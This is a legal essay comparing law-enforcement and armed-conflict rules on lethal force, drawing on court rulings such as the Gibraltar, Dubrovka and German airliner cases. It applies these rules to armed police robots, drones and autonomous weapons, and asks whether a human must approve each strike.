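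The suspects, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, entered Gibraltar on 6 March, and Savage parked a car near the site of the ceremony. A bomb-disposal adviser looked at the car from outside, thought its aerial seemed out of place and reported a suspect car bomb. The soldiers said they were told that there definitely was a bomb. When two of them confronted McCann and Farrell in the street, both suspects made hand movements that looked like an attempt to detonate it, and the soldiers shot them. Seconds later, Savage spun round and moved an arm towards a jacket pocket, and two other soldiers shot him, hitting him sixteen times. None of the three was carrying a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

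Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only if it is "no more than absolutely necessary" to achieve one of a few aims, such as defending a person from unlawful violence. The judges read this as a stricter test than they apply to limits on most other rights. They then considered the soldiers and the operation separately.

The Court cleared the four soldiers because they honestly believed, on the information they had received, that they had to fire to prevent an explosion. It held that a mistaken use of force can be justified if it rests on an honest belief that there were good reasons to hold at the time. Demanding more, it reasoned, would put an unrealistic burden on law enforcement personnel.

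The judges nevertheless found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life (Tan, 1995, *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*). The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar despite having photographs of them and an arrest team near the border. They had made too little allowance for being wrong, and had not seriously considered that the three might be on a reconnaissance trip two days before the ceremony. They had presented "a series of working hypotheses" to the soldiers as certainties. The soldiers were trained to keep shooting, once they opened fire, until the suspect was dead, so a mistake in the briefing was likely to be fatal.

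The case was close. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined it first, had found no violation by eleven votes to six. The British government reasonably argued that intelligence is always incomplete, and that a bomb the size of the one later found in Spain would have killed or badly maimed everyone in the car park. The majority is most persuasive on how the authorities handled information. Commanders could have told the soldiers that the bomb was only suspected, and this would have caused no delay.

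An assumption from the night before left those in the street about as long to decide as it takes to press a button. People made every decision to fire, and they judged sensibly from false premises. An officer who approves force because of a software alert could be in the same position if the screen shows a possible weapon as a certain one.

### Hostages and bystanders

In October 2002, armed Chechen separatists took more than 800 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow and placed explosives in the auditorium. After three days Russian forces filled the building with a knockout gas and stormed it. The Moscow Times reported that 130 hostages died, ten of them children.

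Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* in December 2011. The judges found that the gas was potentially fatal for a weakened person and was a primary cause of many of the deaths, but held that its use was not disproportionate. The hostage-takers might well have blown up everyone in the hall, and the gas left the hostages "a high chance of survival" if the rescue went well. The judges contrasted this with a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court against a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the passengers would have had no chance of survival.

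The judges had little evidence for their finding on the gas. Russia never disclosed the formula, and the judges admitted that they could not evaluate the dose. Officials said they had calculated it for an "average person's reaction", but the hostages had by then spent three days with little food or water.

The judges were much harder on the rescue. Nobody had told most of the medics that there would be gas. The extra staff at the hospitals were mostly surgeons, not specialists in poisoning. Rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, which made them more likely to suffocate. One hospital received 213 victims within half an hour, while the hospital nearest to the theatre took far fewer than planned. According to Courthouse News, the Court ruled that Russia had bungled the operation and awarded the claimants between 9,000 and 66,000 euros each.

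The different results follow from how much time officials had. The European Court of Human Rights said that it may relax the test of absolute necessity where the authorities acted under tremendous time pressure and had little control, so it gave Russia some latitude on the storming. It examined the rescue more closely because officials had about two days to plan for casualties and controlled the streets outside. The same reasoning could count against a police force that used an automatic weapon. The weapon might fire in a fraction of a second, but the force would have had months to choose its settings, and a court could scrutinise them strictly.

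The choice of weapon also affects how much risk to bystanders a court will accept. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, where hundreds of hostages died. The judges accepted that lethal force was justified, as they had in the theatre case, but they found a violation, partly because Russian forces had used indiscriminate weapons, including a tank cannon.

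### The American standard

Police in the United States work under a looser constitutional rule. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court treats shooting a suspect as a seizure. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot and killed an unarmed fifteen-year-old climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The Court rejected the old rule that police could shoot any fleeing felon.

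The Congressional Research Service's *Excessive Force and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) summarises the rule that replaced it. Police may use deadly force to prevent an escape if the suspect threatens the officer with a weapon, or if there is probable cause to believe the suspect has committed a crime involving serious physical harm or the threat of it. The officer must also give a warning if feasible. On its face, this rule lets police shoot a fleeing suspect because of a past violent crime, whereas General comment 36 requires an imminent threat.

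*Graham v. Connor* (1989) concerned a diabetic man who hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious, and police injured the man during the stop that followed. The Court held that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for "split-second judgments" in tense and fast-changing situations. Judges consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect was an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or fleeing. The officer's motives are irrelevant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has not required officers to use the least force available, as long as the force they used was reasonable. Under Principle 9, by contrast, a shot is unlawful if a lesser means would have worked.

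Some federal appeals courts went further in the officer's favour and looked only at the moment of threat. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), holding that judges must also consider relevant earlier events. During a traffic stop in 2016, an officer had stepped onto the sill of a car, the car began to move, and the officer shot the driver dead. The lower courts had considered only about two seconds of the encounter. The Supreme Court left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against the officer. American law has therefore moved only partway towards the Gibraltar judgment, in which careless planning was itself a ground for finding a violation.

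Courts make allowance for split-second judgements because the people making them are in danger. There seems to be little reason to extend that allowance to a robot, or to an operator watching the suspect on a screen in another building.

### The argument that a person must decide

None of these rules was written with armed robots in mind. They require "law enforcement officials" to warn, show restraint and try other means first, but this does not necessarily mean that a person must make each decision to use force.

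Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, argued that a person must judge whether a police use of force is lawful and proportionate. Police have a duty to protect the public, which soldiers do not have towards the enemy. In his view, the judgements that human rights law requires also need more personal involvement than those in armed conflict. An officer has to decide whether a particular individual is about to hurt someone and whether there is still another way to prevent it. He concluded that fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant those without meaningful human control, should have no role in law enforcement.

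He did not object to automation itself. He thought machines can help people do more where those people keep meaningful control. But police who have more control over events should also meet a higher standard of responsibility for the force they use.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) develops the argument test by test. The organisation co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign and wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, so it is not neutral. On necessity, it argues that a machine would miss or misread cues such as tone of voice and facial expression. It adds that people might behave differently in front of a robot, and that the machine could mistake their fear of it for a threat.

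Human Rights Watch holds that weighing force against a threat takes human judgement about a suspect's background, state of mind and demands, and that nobody can program a machine for every situation. It also doubts that a machine could talk a suspect down, which is how police often avoid using lethal force. That prediction is weaker now that software can hold a long, fluent conversation. But conversing well is still different from persuading a terrified man to put down a knife, when a mistake could kill him.

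Human Rights Watch objects on grounds of dignity that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that an algorithm that selects a person for death reduces that person to data. This objection rests on a moral premise, so better sensors would not resolve it. Someone who does not share the premise may reasonably reply that an officer who shoots a suspect in a panic does not show much respect for the suspect's dignity either.

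UN experts have taken their strictest positions on demonstrations, where peaceful and violent people mix and a mask or mock weapon may be part of the protest. Human Rights Watch quotes the Human Rights Committee's General comment 37 (2020), under which police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against people at an assembly. Heyns and another UN rapporteur, Maina Kiai, wrote in a joint report that officers at assemblies must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

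### The reply that machines do not panic

A machine has no life to lose, and Human Rights Watch concedes that autonomous weapons would not react in fear or anger. But it argues that they would also lack the natural human reluctance to kill. Both points are true, but they do not establish whether machines or humans would shoot less often.

The legal side of the reply is stronger. Police may fire in self-defence, but that justification does not cover a robot, which is property, and Heyns listed property among the interests that cannot justify intentional lethal force. If a man attacks a police robot with an axe and nobody else is in danger, the robot may not shoot him, but it can keep its distance or let him break it.

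If a robot had been beside the car in *Barnes v. Felix* instead of the officer, nobody would have been standing on the sill when the car started to move. The driver would have got away, and police would have looked for the car later. Similarly, in many encounters where an officer has a second to decide whether a suspect is pulling out a gun or a phone, a robot can wait until it is clear which.

Robots need not protect themselves, but this advantage comes from having no officer within reach of the suspect, so a remotely controlled robot offers it just as well as an autonomous one. If the robot can wait before firing, it can usually wait for a person to decide. The advantage is therefore a good reason to send robots into dangerous places, but not to let them choose when to fire.

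Calmer soldiers would not have prevented the deaths in Gibraltar. The judges found that the soldiers had acted on what their superiors told them, not that they had panicked. A machine with the same instructions, to shoot anyone who appears to reach for a detonator, would probably have fired too, perhaps sooner.

Waiting for human approval can lead to deaths when a suspect is about to kill somebody else. If a gunman is turning a rifle on a classroom, a machine that fires without approval might save a child when a remote operator would be too slow. Human rights law protects the child's life as well as the suspect's. In this narrow case, the capability arguments would weaken as machines became more reliable, and a total ban would have to be justified by dignity or by the danger that police would use the machine more widely. For ordinary policing, where there is often time to talk, retreat or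 wait, Heyns's conclusion is well supported.

### Armed robots and school drones

In the best-known use of an armed police robot, people chose the target and controlled the robot throughout. In July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. When negotiations failed, police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards the gunman by remote control and set off the charge, killing him.

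The threat was grave enough to satisfy proportionality, but necessity is more debatable. Police said other options would have exposed officers to grave danger, which is plausible, since the gunman was still armed. But he was also cornered, and a robot that could carry a bomb to him might have been able to carry something less lethal. Robots can make it harder to show that killing was unavoidable, because they give police more alternatives.

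In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use remotely operated robots for lethal force in extreme situations, with a senior officer's authorisation. The board reversed itself about a week later, after public protests. The digital-rights group EFF describes San Francisco as the first city to change its policy to ban deadly force by police robots. EFF considers the ban too narrow and wants rules that also cover drones and prohibit less-lethal force, such as pepper spray, rubber bullets and tasers.

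The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium of about that breadth. It would bar police from arming robots against people, using robots in ways likely to injure anyone, or threatening people with them. It would apply even when an officer controls the robot's every movement, so it goes well beyond Heyns's objection to autonomy. One concern is that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them. Weapons could also misfire, and hackers could take control of them.

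Supporters of armed robots reply that keeping officers at a safe distance would let them use irritants where they now use guns. The Policing Project takes this argument seriously and suggests that a task force study it during the moratorium. It argues that waiting is justified because oversight of American police is weak, legal protections often shield officers from liability, and there is too little research on how robots affect the use of force. There is hardly any experience to study because, by its account, no American police force has killed anyone with a robot since Dallas.

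The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that Campus Guardian Angel would run pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026, using drones designed to distract, crash into or fire irritants at a school shooter. The company says trained pilots fly the drones from a remote operations centre, so a person would control each use of force, though that person would be a contractor and not a police officer. EFF objects that the public demonstrations it has seen mostly involve hitting stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. It also warns that a gunman who shoots at a small moving drone may hit children fleeing behind it.

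The UN Human Rights Committee has said in general terms that a state that authorises a company to use potentially lethal force remains responsible for any failure to respect the right to life. The state must strictly limit the company's powers, monitor their use and ensure that operators are adequately trained. The committee also calls for strict independent testing of less-lethal weapons and would restrict their use to trained law enforcement officials. A contractor firing irritants from a drone would not meet the restriction on users unless the state had given the pilot police powers.

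## The two tests applied to the same machine

A government can fly the same armed drone over a battlefield one month and over its own capital the next. Suppose the drone carries a camera, a heat sensor, a loudspeaker, a gun and a few small missiles, and its software can recognise faces, weapons, vehicles and other aircraft. A shot that international humanitarian law permits over the battlefield may be an unlawful killing over the capital, because the law that applies there counts harm to different people and weighs it against different things.

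| | Proportionality in attack (IHL) | Proportionality in law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | Civilians and their property, but not the lawful target | The person facing the force, and bystanders |
| What justifies the harm? | The concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | The threat the person poses, and the lawful aim |
| Must lethal force be the last resort? | No, if the target is lawful | Yes |
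| Must the threat be imminent? | No | Yes, and it must be a threat of death or serious injury |
| What if the facts change? | Call off the attack if the target is no longer lawful or the civilian harm would be excessive | Stop once the threat has passed or a lesser means would work |

The first row makes the most difference, since an attack on an enemy soldier who is alone requires no weighing under IHL. Law enforcement rules are also stricter about bystanders. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013) explains that police must avoid harming bystanders as far as possible, whereas IHL forbids only excessive harm to them. Strictly speaking, the last-resort requirement belongs to the separate test of necessity.

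A third proportionality rule applies to states. A state that suffers an armed attack may defend itself under the UN Charter, but its response as a whole must be proportionate to that attack. A state can meet this standard and still bomb a particular house unlawfully, and an aggressor's strikes can each comply with IHL even though its war is illegal. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal reason to exclude autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance. In her view, their legality depends mostly on how people program them and when people switch them on. But she would not use them for anticipatory strikes, which a state makes before the attack it fears, because the law on such strikes is vague and the weapons are unpredictable.

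### A fighter asleep at home

In January 2012 the ICRC brought 22 practitioners and academics from 16 countries to Geneva to discuss when the rules on the conduct of hostilities apply and when those on law enforcement do. They considered five scenarios from a conflict between a government and an armed group. Gaggioli's account of the meeting reports the participants' views without naming them, and does not state the ICRC's own position. A drone could replace the soldiers in three of the scenarios.

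In one case, a member of the armed group is asleep at home with his wife and two children, in territory the government controls, and the army has found the house. A missile would certainly kill him and would have a one in three chance of killing each of the others. Under IHL, the expected harm is one civilian death, which the attacker must weigh against the advantage of removing one fighter. Under law enforcement rules, the fighter's own death also counts, so the attacker must weigh two expected deaths against the threat he poses while asleep.

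The experts disagreed about which rules applied. A small majority chose IHL because it is the more specific law, written for armed conflict. They argued that a fighter is a lawful target because of his role, and that requiring soldiers to wait until he threatened somebody would treat him as a civilian. The minority replied that almost everything else in the scenario resembled policing, since the man was isolated and not fighting, and troops could probably capture him. Fighters in such conflicts also seldom wear uniforms, which makes them harder to identify with certainty.

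Some human rights bodies have sided with the minority in similar cases. The UN Human Rights Committee found that police in Bogotá used disproportionate force against unarmed suspected guerrillas after lying in wait for them at a house. It also criticised the police for giving no warning or chance to surrender. In *Gül v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights called force against a member of a Kurdish armed group at his home "grossly disproportionate", since he had not attacked anyone. Experts who favoured IHL objected that the European Court usually ignores the existence of an armed conflict, and so gives no guidance on how the two bodies of law fit together. The objection is fair, but it leaves the question open, so a programmer has no settled answer to look up.

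Soldiers might reduce the disagreement in practice. Most of the experts who would have permitted the strike thought that a reasonable commander would probably order a capture anyway, because a prisoner can provide intelligence and killing a father can turn a village against the government. Gaggioli also reports the ICRC's view that troops should not kill a fighter whom they could clearly capture at no extra risk to themselves, though some experts denied that this was a legal rule. A drone that applied only the legal minimum would lose the commander's preference for capture.

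The drone's heat sensor might count four people in the house, and its camera might have matched the man's face when he came home, but neither can establish that he still belongs to the group. All the experts agreed that if he were a civilian who had taken part in fighting in the past, the army could not attack him on sight even under IHL. Asleep, he would look the same on the drone's sensors whether he was such a civilian or a current member of the group. The sensors also cannot show whether an arrest would succeed, which may depend on whether other fighters in the village would come to his aid.

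One expert warned against making the choice of law depend on how much control the government has over an area. The expert argued that judges can assess that afterwards, but soldiers making split-second decisions need simple rules. This argument is persuasive for an ambush, but less so when a drone is circling above a sleeping man, because somebody probably has time to ask whether troops could reach the house.

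### A car speeding towards a checkpoint

In another scenario, a car approaches a military checkpoint at high speed and ignores an order to stop. The soldiers usually don't know whether the driver is a fighter or a civilian taking no part in the fighting. If they knew the driver was a fighter, IHL would apply and they could attack at once. If they knew the driver was such a civilian, law enforcement rules would apply.

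The experts broadly agreed that soldiers in doubt should use an *escalation of force*, which means warning first, then showing they are ready to shoot, then using less lethal means if they have them, and shooting to kill only as a last resort. But the experts disagreed about where this duty comes from. Many derived it from IHL, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to check a target and to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Others based it on law enforcement rules or on the soldiers' right to defend themselves.

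Some experts thought that IHL does not permit soldiers to use any force against a person they must presume to be a civilian, whereas law enforcement rules let them use limited force to make the driver stop. On this reading, IHL is stricter, so it would be wrong to program the drone on the assumption that anything the police may do is also permitted in an attack.

A sensor can measure the car's speed and distance and detect braking, but it cannot determine whether the driver intends to attack, has not understood the sign or is rushing somebody to hospital. To reduce this doubt before any car arrives, the experts suggested asking local people what kind of signs would make them stop. They also noted that the layout of a checkpoint can reduce the need to shoot. The drone could fly out to meet the car and warn the driver further from the soldiers.

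Some experts thought that frequent recent attacks could justify moving to lethal force more quickly. This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose that one in a hundred cars that fail to stop carries a bomb in a quiet month, and one in ten does after a week of attacks. The danger is ten times greater, but a drone that fired at every such car would still hit nine harmless ones for each one carrying a bomb. A decision to fire therefore requires evidence about the particular car as well as the recent attacks.

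### Gunmen inside a protest

In one scenario considered by experts, more than a hundred people gather in the capital to protest against the government's treatment of the rebels. Some throw rocks at soldiers, and fighters hidden among them open fire with rifles. The vast majority of the experts favoured what Gaggioli calls a "parallel approach", in which IHL governs force against the fighters and law enforcement rules govern force against the rioters. Throwing rocks in a riot does not normally make a civilian a lawful target, and the presence of fighters does not make the rest of the crowd combatants.

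The drone would have to apply both tests at once to people standing side by side. If a fighter is shooting, either test can permit lethal force against him. If he has stopped and slung his rifle over his shoulder, he is still a lawful target under IHL, provided the expected harm to the crowd is not excessive. Under law enforcement rules, nobody may kill him unless he poses an imminent threat.

The camera can detect the rifle but not whether its owner belongs to the armed group. In a separate scenario, involving a criminal gang working alongside rebels, the experts thought law enforcement rules should apply to gang members who were not taking a direct part in the hostilities. They also observed that a gang extorting money and an armed group collecting "taxes" can look identical from outside.

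Several experts doubted that soldiers could follow two sets of rules in the same street. The ICRC has since said that it supports the parallel approach, but that it may be appropriate to treat everyone under law enforcement rules if it is too difficult to tell rioters from fighters. That would be a sensible default for a machine with the same difficulty, but it would let a fighter who is not yet threatening anyone use the crowd as cover until he is ready to shoot.

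The choice of law also affects what the drone may carry. Police can lawfully use tear gas to disperse a riot, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Similarly, police may use expanding bullets in some circumstances, but armed forces may not use them in combat. Whoever loads the drone therefore partly decides in advance which set of rules its use can comply with.

### An unidentified drone over an airport

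The 2012 meeting did not cover countries at peace, where a different problem has become urgent. In August 2026, after a failed drone attack on Leipzig airport, German politicians argued over whether the police or the armed forces should stop such drones. *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?* (Volmer, 2026) cites an expert who thought the police would be unable to cope by the time attackers used fibre-optic drones. A pilot steers these through a thin cable, so radio jamming does not affect them.

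If the armed drone is guarding an airport in peacetime and an unknown drone crosses the fence, IHL does not apply because there is no armed conflict, so the intruder is not a military objective. Under law enforcement rules, the people in charge must consider what it threatens and whether jamming it or halting flights would be enough. The two tests differ much less here because nobody is on board. Gaggioli notes that human rights law deals with force against objects under other rights, such as the right to property. But falling wreckage and stray bullets can kill people, and that risk must be considered under either test.

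The sensors may establish the intruder's size, speed and course, but are much less likely to establish who sent it. If a foreign army is attacking the airport, an armed conflict may have begun and IHL may apply, whereas a careless hobbyist is a matter for the police. Daniel Günther, the premier of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, argued in *Günter* (2026) that foreign drone threats can hardly be distinguished from domestic ones, so the armed forces should be able to act inside the country.

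Germany's parliament widened the armed forces' powers in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). They may now use jammers or weapons against drones when civilian authorities ask for help. Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, opposes going further by stretching the constitutional concept of defence. She considers the existing division of work between the police and the armed forces sound, as long as they rehearse crises together.

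Groh's position fits the international rules better than it might seem. Most of the experts in 2012 rejected the idea that the test depends on whether soldiers or police use the force. A soldier who shoots down a hobbyist's drone at the request of the police is doing police work and must follow police rules. Not knowing who sent a drone may be a good reason to use the army's equipment, but it does not justify applying the army's test.

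Germany's arrangements have also been criticised on practical grounds. Thomas Röwekamp, who chairs the defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, said in *Über 40 Behörden kümmern sich um die Luftsicherheit* (2026) that more than 40 authorities deal with air security. The Bundestag's research service (2025) had earlier compared the legal bases for military action against drones to a complex keyboard, and warned that they did not always help the armed forces to act effectively. An operator needs to know which legal basis applies before a drone is over the runway.

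### When counting lives is unlawful

The peacetime case is very different when the aircraft has people on board. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Six people challenged the law, arguing that it allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void.

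Suppose hijackers are flying an airliner with 100 passengers towards a stadium that holds 20,000 people. A machine programmed to minimise deaths would shoot the airliner down. The Court held that the state may not authorise this, because that would use the passengers as a means to save others and treat them as objects. The number of people in the stadium makes no difference to that objection.

Supporters of the law argued that the passengers were going to die anyway, but the Court answered that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. Supporters also argued that passengers consent to this risk when they board, which the Court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". The strongest argument for shooting is the state's duty to protect the people on the ground. The Court gave this argument more attention and accepted that the duty exists, but held that the state may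 fulfil it only by constitutional means. Someone who thinks the state is as responsible for the deaths it fails to prevent as for those it causes will find this hard to accept.

The Court also doubted that anyone would know enough to decide. Associations of pilots and cabin crew told the judges that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening inside a hijacked aircraft, that messages from the cabin are unreliable, and that the situation can change in seconds. A minister would therefore be acting on suspicion. In January 2003 an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he later landed without resisting arrest. Software that relied on his course and threats could easily have classified him as an attacker.

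Better sensors would reduce this doubt but would not answer the objection about using people as a means. That objection does not arise if the aircraft is unmanned or carries only attackers, who can save themselves by turning away. Even then, the Court required the decision-maker to consider people whom the debris might hit. The Court also found that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency, a limit it relaxed in 2012.

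The ruling is German law, and the judges confined it to operations outside a state of war. An army at war may accept some incidental civilian deaths, but under the ruling the German state in peacetime may not deliberately kill even one innocent passenger to save others. The table cannot show this difference.

### Choosing the law before the test

Neither test includes a rule for when it applies. Someone first has to decide whether there is an armed conflict, whether this use of force is part of it, and whether the person in view is a lawful target. These are legal judgements, and governments dispute them. Turkey, for example, did not accept that its fighting with Kurdish rebels was an armed conflict. At the 2012 meeting, a few experts denied that human rights law binds soldiers in wartime at all, although they accepted much the same restraint as a matter of policy.

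Colombia's armed forces have tried to simplify the choice. A colonel told the meeting that troops receive one of two sets of rules, a red card for combat or a blue card for law enforcement, and that the battalion commander decides which applies. Deep in the jungle, where there are only fighters, the card is red. The commander can also choose blue against an enemy who is already very weak. The experts liked the clarity, but only one card can apply at a time, which does not work when gunmen are inside a protest.

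A drone could have a similar switch in its software. On the red setting, it might identify a known fighter walking unarmed through a town, detect nobody else nearby and fire. If law enforcement rules applied there, this would be an arbitrary killing, even though the software had worked as designed. Wrongly choosing the blue setting is usually safer, since IHL seldom obliges anyone to attack. But the drone could then use tear gas in combat, and soldiers could die while it waited for a threat to become imminent.

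Brehm argues in *Defending the Boundary* (2017) that people must keep enough control over an autonomous weapon to determine in time which rules govern it, and to change its operation if different rules come to apply. She explains that IHL sometimes lets an attacker strike anyone who belongs to a category, such as enemy fighters, which leaves some room for autonomous weapons. Human rights law generally requires a judgement about the particular person, so she wants a human personally engaged in every use of force outside combat.

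Her demand for timely control is hard to dispute, whatever one thinks of the rest of her argument. A riot can turn into a battle within minutes, and the fighting can stop just as quickly. An operator who receives a request to fire, and sees only a face, a rifle and a percentage on the screen, needs to know which card the drone is using and must be able to change it.

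## Whether a human must approve attacks in armed conflict

An army could let the drone fire at whatever matches its target profile without the operator's approval. Apart from its rules on mines, international humanitarian law does not mention autonomous weapons, so a prohibition on this would have to come from the general rules on attacks. Those rules do not require a person to approve every strike, but on the most convincing reading, they do require it where a human check is feasible and would make the attack safer for civilians. Much of the disagreement is about how often that is the case.

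### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC made a detailed case for human judgement in a position paper of October 2025, which it reissued in March 2026. Its argument has four steps:

1. The rules on attacks bind people, namely those who plan, decide upon or carry out attacks.
2. To apply the rules, somebody has to judge the particular situation.
3. People may not hand that judgement to a machine process.
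4. People must therefore determine whether attacks are lawful.

The ICRC accepts that a commander can make the determination when activating the weapon, before anyone knows what it will hit. It does not say that a person must also approve each strike.

Whether a human must approve an attack depends on when the attack begins. In the ICRC's view, each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target, it carries out an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. If the attack began only when the sensors found a target, no person would be there to judge it. In support, the ICRC cites a treaty on landmines, under which several rules that usually apply to attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

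The mine treaty is a reasonable precedent, but the rest of the reasoning is nearly circular. The argument is that the attack starts at activation because people must make the judgements, and activation is the last point at which they can.

The ICRC attaches strict conditions to this concession and wants a new treaty to make them binding. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow the rest to strike only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and would limit how long, how widely and how often they could strike. It would also require effective human supervision.

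The ICRC believes that a rigorous legal review of new weapons should already produce many of these limits, but acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires. The limits are close to current practice. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene.

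### People as the bearers of the duties

Even critics of the ICRC's conclusions accept that the legal duties fall on people. Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law regulates how people use weapons and imposes no duties on the weapons themselves. Nobody expects a rifle to tell a soldier from a farmer. An autonomous weapon is not an agent either, so in Wood's view it cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The person who deploys it is the attacker, and the weapon carries out the process that person started, much as a shell follows the path that the gun crew set.

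Wood therefore treats the question of who decides as relevant. Wood and the ICRC both hold that a person makes the legal decision when deploying the weapon, but they disagree about how many deployments can be lawful.

Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. The attacker can bomb the building and kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that fires without anyone approving each shot. The drone recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. It will probably shoot three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, so either weapon would pass that test. But Wood concludes that bombing the building would be illegal, because the drone would kill fewer civilians.

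The example gives good reason to think that an autonomous weapon can be lawful even when its mistakes are foreseeable. But it relies on treating the building as the target, and the drone, unlike a bomb, picks out people one at a time. A soldier who went in and shot a cleaner could not defend the shot by saying that the target was the command centre. Under the ICRC's definition, each person the drone selects is the target of a separate attack, so the attacker must do everything feasible to verify that each of them is a lawful target.

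Wood also gives the attacker only two weapons. Suppose there were a third, a drone that sent a picture to an operator before each shot. If the operator could tell a mop from a rifle, the duty to minimise civilian harm would favour this drone for the same reason that it favoured the other drone over the bomb. Its feasibility would depend on the radio link and on how long the drone could wait for the operator's decision in a room full of armed soldiers.

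An autonomous weapon can reduce the number of people who have these duties at the moment of firing. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites the British military manual, which places responsibility for precautions on anyone with discretion in how to carry out an attack. This can include "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". In an infantry assault, many people have some discretion, and each can decline to shoot. If a machine chooses among the targets, the soldiers' discretion passes to the machine, which has no legal duties. Only the people who planned the attack and sent the machine are still bound.

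### How much depends on context

The ICRC's claim that the rules require judgement about the situation applies more to some targets than others. The ICRC says that the status of enemy weapons, radars and warships is fairly stable, unlike that of a civilian truck that an army is using temporarily. Wood goes further and describes much of the work in a war between regular armies as object recognition. If the object is a tank, attacking it is usually permissible, provided that the risk to nearby civilians is acceptable.

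Wood extends this to soldiers, because they wear uniforms. The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so an attacker does not have to guess what the enemy is thinking. Wood holds that machines can reliably recognise the usual signs, such as laying down a weapon and raising both hands. This is plausible for a soldier standing in the open, but the ICRC's hardest examples include a wounded man who waves his arms because he is in pain.

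Wood responds to such examples by arguing that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. A pilot who repeatedly strafes a trench cannot see which soldiers below are already too badly hurt to fight, and the law does not require the pilot to know. Wood would hold a drone with poor sensors to a similarly modest standard.

But someone chose those sensors, and the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. The ICRC also warns that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, especially if an army uses them in swarms. The pilot flies home after a few passes, but a swarm could find and shoot every soldier in the trench, including the wounded. For attacks on people, the ICRC's argument is stronger.

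In wars where fighters wear no uniform, Wood suggests holding fire until a person does something hostile, such as pointing a weapon at troops, which a machine could look for. It would miss a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by mobile phone, and Wood accepts that a cautious program would treat both as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence that they were not. The army would miss some lawful targets but kill fewer civilians. This is a useful reply to the ICRC because a machine that cannot judge a situation may still be able to detect that the situation is unclear and hold fire.

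### Whether a machine may do the judging

The claim that people cannot delegate legal judgement to a machine can mean either that machines are not good enough at it or that the law would forbid the delegation however good they became. The ICRC makes both claims, arguing that nobody can reduce these judgements to numbers in a target profile and that it is for people to determine what is lawful. Better technology could weaken the argument about capability, so a permanent prohibition has to rest on the law.

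Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, finds no requirement in Additional Protocol I that a human approve each attack. Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attacker to take every feasible step to check that the target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one assessed.

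Armies already divide these tasks among many people. Under NATO's procedure for planned strikes, analysts build a file on the target and others check the quality of the intelligence. Legal advisers help ensure that the target is lawful, a commander approves it, and somebody identifies it again just before the attack. People are still responsible for the attack, but no single judgement covers all of it.

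Sari then considers the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to an assigned area and circles there. It compares each radar signal it detects with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives onto a match. Suppose an officer launches one at noon and it hits a radar at half past one. By noon, people have decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and set how close a match the munition needs. They cannot have verified the particular radar it will hit, because the munition itself finds and identifies that radar only after launch.

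Sari concludes that the officer cannot complete the duty of verification at noon. The officer cannot complete the proportionality assessment then either, because nobody can judge the military advantage of destroying a radar, or know who lives next to it, before knowing which radar it is.

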